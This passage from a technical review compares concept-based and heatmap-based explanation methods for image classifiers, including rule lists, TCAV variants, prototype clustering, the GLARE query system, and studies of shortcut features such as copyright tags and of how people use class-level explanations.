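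De Santis and colleagues conclude that several formulas can compensate for missing concepts, and the last column suggests how. A disjunction of rules is one way of combining concepts, so the unrestricted network could learn it if it helped. Yet with nine concepts this network is hardly better than one weighted sum. The limit must come from the concepts themselves, probably because some animals have the same values for all nine, so no list of rules using only those concepts could tell them apart.

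Because the selector receives the image as input, it can choose one formula for the first animal and another for the second. This choice adds information that the concepts lack. Most of the gain from a second rule therefore seems to come from the selector, which De Santis and colleagues acknowledge is a black box.

In another of their tests, the selector's job is easy to understand. Each image shows two digits with an arithmetic sign between them, and only the digits are concepts. The right description has four formulas, and the selector has to choose among them based on the sign. A version of their model that searches for formulas recovered the form of all four almost perfectly, though it gave one subtraction as the first digit minus 0.83 times the second. Several rules are clearly correct here, but only because the sign is not one of the concepts.

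The conjunctions failed completely on the full bird list, where guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of "and", since one wrong concept makes the whole rule fail. If a rule has 112 conditions and the classifier gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it will get all of them right only 0.3% of the time. A weighted sum can still give the right answer when a few concepts are wrong. This is a practical reason to prefer sums when the concepts are unreliable, but it doesn't show how an ordinary network decides.

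### Rules written by experts

People can also write the rules themselves. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, present a system called FLUENT, in which experts write one or more rules for each class and the system ranks them for each image. It uses a classifier and a separate predictor for each concept, and gives each rule this score:

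score = P(predicted label | the rule's class) × sum of P(predicted concepts | c) × P(c)

The sum covers every combination c of the rule's concepts that satisfies the rule. A rule scores high if its class fits the predicted label and its conditions fit the predicted concepts, allowing for each predictor's error rate. FLUENT then divides each score by the total and shows the highest-scoring rule with pictures of its concepts.

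Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 pretrained networks on artificial images with 16 invented concepts and three classes, each with two rules. With the best network, the system identified the correct rule for 96.7% of the 300 test images. Two versions of another network, pretrained differently, both classified over 94% of the images correctly, but the system identified the correct rule for 93.7% of the images with one version and 54.0% with the other. Guessing between the two rules of the correct class would give about 50%, so a network can classify images accurately even when the system identifies the rules barely better than chance.

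The other test used photographs of three groups of bees. Each group had only one rule, so no class required a choice between rules. The top rule was correct for 43.8–98.2% of the photographs, depending on the network. For all 12 networks, the class that rule belonged to was correct less often than the classifier's own label. These figures may be too high because all 600 test photographs were also used to estimate how often the classifier makes mistakes. The bee's group determined which rule counted as correct, and nobody had confirmed that the concepts were visible in each photograph. The team did not test whether the explanations help people.

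Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. On the artificial images, a ResNet-50 gave the correct label 39.0% of the time, while the class of the top rule was correct 85.3% of the time. So for at least 46% of the images, the top rule belonged to a class the network had not chosen, and it can hardly explain the network's choice.

### Known rules as a test

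The designers of these models chose to give each class several rules, and in the memory model they also chose to make each rule a conjunction, so the models don't prove that an ordinary network works by several rules. An ordinary network can reach the same accuracy in another way. For the 50 animals with all 85 concepts, an ordinary network and a single weighted sum per class were both 97.6% accurate, so accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses several rules per class or one weighted sum.

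A defender of built-in rules can reply that they provide the only ground truth for scoring an explanation method. With an ordinary network, researchers can check whether a list of rules predicts the network's answers, but CoReX showed that different lists can do this equally well. Researchers can tell that a list is wrong despite predicting well only if they know the classifier's rules.

Testing methods on known rules can separate good ones from bad ones. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which the labels followed known rules, including conjunctions and disjunctions. Four programs had to find the rules from the imperfect predictions of a network trained with 15% of the concept labels. Popper found the rules perfectly, while the other three did poorly even when given the correct concepts.

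That test scores programs on learning rules from data, which is a different task from explaining a classifier. A network trained on labels that follow a rule may have learned something else, as with CoReX's faces. The reply is therefore strongest for classifiers that compute their answers from the rules, though even in these the selector can bypass the rules.

The memory model for digit totals avoids this problem because its selector received only the predicted concepts and its memory held exactly the correct rules. It could therefore serve as a control for testing masking searches. A search on its images should return four rules for a total of 3 and ten for a total of 9. A method that passed this test could still fail on an ordinary network whose features don't match any human words.

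## What a class-level explanation leaves out

A hypothetical network labels 100 photographs "church". It recognises the 50 interiors by their pews and the 50 exteriors by their steeples. TCAV measures the share of a class's photographs in which a small step towards a concept raises the class score. If a step towards "pews" raises the "church" score only in the interiors, and a step towards "steeple" raises it only in the exteriors, each concept gets a TCAV score of 0.5.

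*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* interprets a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect, and TCAV's significance test discards concepts whose scores average 0.5. The analyst would therefore discard both of the concepts that decide the class. A concept that decides only a fifth of the photographs would score 0.2, which looks like evidence against "church".

This result depends on what a step towards "pews" does in the exteriors, where there are no pews. The table also gives scores for α-TCAV, the version by Schnoor and colleagues that counts a slope near zero as half a vote:

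| Effect of a step towards "pews" in the exteriors | TCAV | α-TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| clearly raises the score | 1 | about 1 |
| no effect | 0.5 | about 0.75 |
| clearly lowers the score | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

α-TCAV rescues the pews if they are merely irrelevant outdoors, but not if they count against "church" there, perhaps because they look like park benches. In the first row, pews seem to matter for every church, and the analyst still doesn't learn that there are two kinds.

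The spread of the scores might help more than their average. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested TCAV on networks for which they knew certain concepts were irrelevant, such as the colour of a bar when the task was to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The irrelevant concepts typically scored 0 or 1, rarely 0.5, and could flip between 0 and 1 when the team resampled the example images. Pews that score 0.5 in every run would not fit this pattern.

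### Scoring a concept only where it appears

Another solution is to leave the exteriors out when testing pews. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, score pews and frescoes only on church interiors, and steeples only on exteriors. The score then no longer depends on how common the concept is in the class. They also measure how much a concept contributes, while TCAV records only the sign of its effect:

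1. Find the concept's direction by subtracting the average response to random images from the average response to examples of the concept. Average this over all positions, which leaves one weight for each of the layer's channels.
2. Use the weights to map where in the photograph the network detects the concept.
3. Start from a representation made up entirely of zeros and move in small steps to the photograph's real one, adding up the changes in the class score. This credits each part of the representation with a share of the score.
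4. Keep the positive shares, weight them by the concept's channels and its map, and add them up.
5. Average the totals over the chosen photographs, 200 in the team's experiments.

If half the images in the class are interiors, and pews contribute 0.4 in every interior and nothing in the exteriors, their average contribution is 0.2 over the whole class but 0.4 over the interiors.

To choose the right photographs, though, the analyst must already know that churches come in two kinds and must have thought of testing pews. The score should also be reported with the number of churches in which the concept matters, because frescoes that matter in two churches out of 100 could score as high as pews that matter in 50. The analyst can't add up the scores to see how much of the decision is unexplained, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

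The team tested the method on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They trained five networks, adding a small tag with the letter C, T or Z to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the photographs, and then swapped the tags to see whether the wrong letter changed each network's predictions. The contributions mostly matched what each network relied on. TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the tags for every network trained with tags, even though those networks differed greatly in how much they relied on the tags.

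The network trained with a tag on every photograph had learned to predict "zebra" whenever it detected neither a C nor a T, and did not use the Z. *Visual-TCAV* correctly attributed almost none of the prediction to the Z. But it couldn't measure the effect of the missing C and T, because it scores concepts only where they appear.

Explanations of single photographs can also expose mistakes that look harmless in a class average. One network labelled a photograph of an ox "dalmatian", and the concept "spotted" supplied more than half of the dalmatian score. An analyst who knew only that the network uses spots to identify dalmatians would have thought this reasonable.

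### Finding the groups by sorting the decisions

An analyst who doesn't know the groups in advance can explain each photograph separately and sort the explanations. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) illustrate why this is needed in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Their network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average of all the heatmaps highlighted the middle of the picture.

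One method makes a heatmap for every photograph of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size and groups similar ones. It also measures how well separated the groups are, so people know which classes to look at first.

This method identified the four kinds of "horse" decision mentioned at the start, two of which relied on a copyright tag. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images that researchers had used for years without noticing the tag. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

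The Ferrari example is also a reason for caution about the church example. If adding the tag can make the classifier label a car as a horse, a step towards the tag would probably raise the "horse" score in untagged horse photographs too. The tag's TCAV score might then be close to 1, not 0.2. The analyst would see that the tag mattered, but only if they had thought to test it.

Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network trained for the same task, but that network used a different shortcut. It recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that a program had added to make the pictures square. The researchers missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only by sorting the heatmaps. Such shortcuts are still common. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) lists image classifiers that rely on backgrounds and watermarks, and medical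 ones that rely on hospital identifiers or scanner properties.

Heatmaps show where the evidence is in an image, so a single reason can look like two if the evidence appears in different places. This is probably why the tag produced two groups of horses instead of one.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, which found the brown, white and black hens, avoids this by sorting decisions according to what the network detected. Its team calls the method prototypical concept-based explanation. It works like this:

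1. For each training photograph of a class, trace the class score back through the network to find how much each unit in a chosen layer contributed. The result is a list of numbers, ν.
2. Fit a chosen number of overlapping clusters to these lists. Each cluster is a prototype, with an average list μ, a spread Σ and a share λ of the class.
3. For a new photograph, calculate how likely its list is under the fitted clusters. A low value marks an unusual decision.
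4. Subtract the average list of the nearest prototype. The differences show which units contributed more or less than usual.

In symbols, the likelihood of a list is

p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

where each N is a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. The units have no names, so the team shows people cropped photographs in which each unit mattered most.

One flamingo photograph differed slightly from its prototype, flamingos standing in water, with the "water" unit contributing more and the "red" unit less. This comparison shows which units mattered for that photograph and whether the same units usually matter.

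To check that the clusters were meaningful, the team pooled the photographs of eight related species, such as eight kinds of cat, fitted eight prototypes and tested whether new photographs were assigned to the right one. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| What the lists contain | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| each unit's contribution to the class score | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
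| each unit's strongest response | 27.5% | 39.5% | 36.1% |

Contributions work much better than responses, because a unit can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the class. However, the network had learned to tell these species apart, so two kinds of hen in the same class may be harder to separate.

The analyst sets the number of prototypes, so the method can't show how many rules a class needs. The team's charts of hens and ice bears have eight groups each because the team chose eight. With one prototype, the class "fireboat" looked like boats spraying water, and boats that weren't spraying appeared only when the team added more prototypes. The class "carton" contained a cluster of cats sitting in boxes, where the network used the cat as evidence for the carton. That cluster also got its own prototype only when the team increased the number of prototypes.

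The method is good at flagging images that don't belong to any class. For networks trained on birds, its ratings of how unusual an image is separated bird photographs from unrelated images with an average score of 98.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A simple check of the network's confidence averaged 92.0. On two other image collections, a competing method did slightly better. These tests used only one prototype per class, so they aren't evidence that a class needs several.

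A typical decision can still be a bad one. The most characteristic feature of the main "carton" prototype was a grey Chinese watermark on the photographs, so the method would treat a decision based on the watermark as typical. It also treated a blurry, unrelated picture as a normal "Windsor tie" because many of the training photographs of ties were blurry.

### Whether people can use class-level explanations

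Schrouff and colleagues compared what people gain from the two kinds of explanation. They showed 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners 40 photographs from the internet, many of them hard cases such as a cross between a donkey and a zebra. For each photograph, participants decided whether they would call it a zebra and whether they expected a particular network to do so.

Every group received basic facts about the network, including its accuracy and a few of its predictions. The first group got nothing else. The second also saw a class-level explanation, which showed how much concepts such as "striped", "horse shape" and "savannah" generally mattered for "zebra". The third saw the class-level explanation and the same concepts' scores for each photograph.

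| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions | Agreement between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| class-level | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| class-level and single-image | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The class-level explanation did not help, and may have hurt slightly.

The apparent harm may not be real, because the published figures are inconsistent. The first group's overall accuracy of 69% is higher than its accuracy on any of the three types of photograph that the team reports separately (65%, 66% and 68%). Recalculating from the separate figures gives overall accuracies of about 66%, 65% and 78% for the three groups. On these numbers, the class-level explanation makes practically no difference, while the single-image scores still give a clear advantage.

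The single-image scores may also have revealed the network's prediction. They measure how much each concept accounts for the change in the network's "zebra" probability between an uninformative image, such as a blank one, and the photograph. If the probability is close to zero for the photograph, there is little change to account for, and the scores will usually be close to zero too. For the donkey-zebra cross, every concept scored zero, and the network had not predicted "zebra". A participant could learn to infer the prediction from the scores without understanding much about the network. Some participants wondered whether zeros meant "not a zebra".

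The team acknowledges that the task favors single-image explanations, since every question was about one photograph. The Oregon State study of attention graphs had the same bias. A fairer test of a class summary would ask people to audit the network, for example by finding a planted shortcut or predicting which new collection of photographs it would get wrong.

It is also unclear how much the class-level explanation helped the third group, because no group saw the single-image scores alone. Some participants said they combined the two, for instance by giving more weight to a photograph's score for "animal" because that concept mattered more for the class.

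### Asking a rule list questions

Rule lists can be too long to read, so GLARE, Vasu and Mangannavar's system, lets people ask questions about them instead. Its database stores the minimal sufficient sets for every photograph. A user might ask what percentage of bedrooms depend on both the bed and the wall. One language model turns the question into a database query based on one of 24 templates, and a second model puts the result into a sentence. The system also shows a few of the photographs the answer is based on.

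When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, GLARE produced a sentence listing walls in 80% of cases and sofas in 60%. The sentence omits that these percentages come from only about 15 photographs.

Vasu and Mangannavar trained the main version on 50,000 artificial questions and checked whether its queries returned the right results:

| Questions | Number | Right results |
|---|---|---|
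| familiar types | 500 | 95.2% |
| familiar types, about a new collection of photographs | 500 | 89.6% |
| familiar types, with spelling mistakes | 275 | 79.6% |
| familiar types, with words missing | 303 | 42.6% |
| familiar types, in unfamiliar wording | 182 | 45.1% |
| types that need a new form of query | 118 | 19.5% |

For comparison, a simple keyword-matching program got 74.4% of the questions in the first row right. GLARE was especially poor at casually worded questions (12% right) and questions with double negatives (none right). Even among the familiar types, it got only 49% right on questions about combinations of objects, which are the closest to asking for a rule.

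GLARE's mistakes are also hard to notice. When it can't handle a question, it usually runs the closest query it can produce. As a result, 99.3% of the queries for the last two rows ran without an error, but only 35% gave the right result. Vasu and Mangannavar regard this as failing gracefully, but a refusal would be safer for an auditor, who may not notice that the query answers a different question.

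The tests involved no human participants, so there is no evidence yet that GLARE helps people understand a classifier. They also measured only whether GLARE read the database correctly. If the sufficient sets in the database misrepresent the network, a correct reading of them will misrepresent it too.

### Rare rules

Kim and colleagues point out that people who have only heatmaps must look through the pictures one by one before they can draw a conclusion about the class. How many they need depends on how common the reason is. If a reason applies to a share p of the photographs, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random ones is

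1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the copyright tag affects 20% of horse photographs, a random sample of 14 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected photograph. For a shortcut that affects 1% of a class, an auditor needs 299 photographs for the same chance. An auditor with dozens of classes to check won't look at that many, and needs a summary.

People usually shorten a summary by dropping the rare rules. Twenty rules covered about 85% of the street and bedroom photographs that Vasu and colleagues tested, so a shortcut could affect one photograph in ten and still be missing from the list. Someone whose photograph was labelled because of that shortcut would not learn why from the twenty rules, even if the rules are accurate for everyone else.

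Keeping every rare rule can also cause an auditor who reads hundreds of them to overlook the one that matters. Many of the rules may come from a mislabelled region or a score just below the pass mark. GLARE makes the search easier with a template for finding the least common objects in a class, but it can find only things named in the vocabulary, and few vocabularies have a word for a copyright tag or blue padding. Sorting the decisions into clusters doesn't require names, but a small cluster can be merged into a larger one if the analyst chooses too few clusters.

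A rule's share of the class is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The copyright tag was on only a fifth of the horse photographs, but pasting it into a photograph of a car could make the classifier call the car a horse. An auditor could test other rare rules by pasting the object into photographs of other classes and counting how many labels change. A rule that came from a mislabelled region should change few labels, while a real shortcut could change many, even if it accounts for only 1% of its own class.
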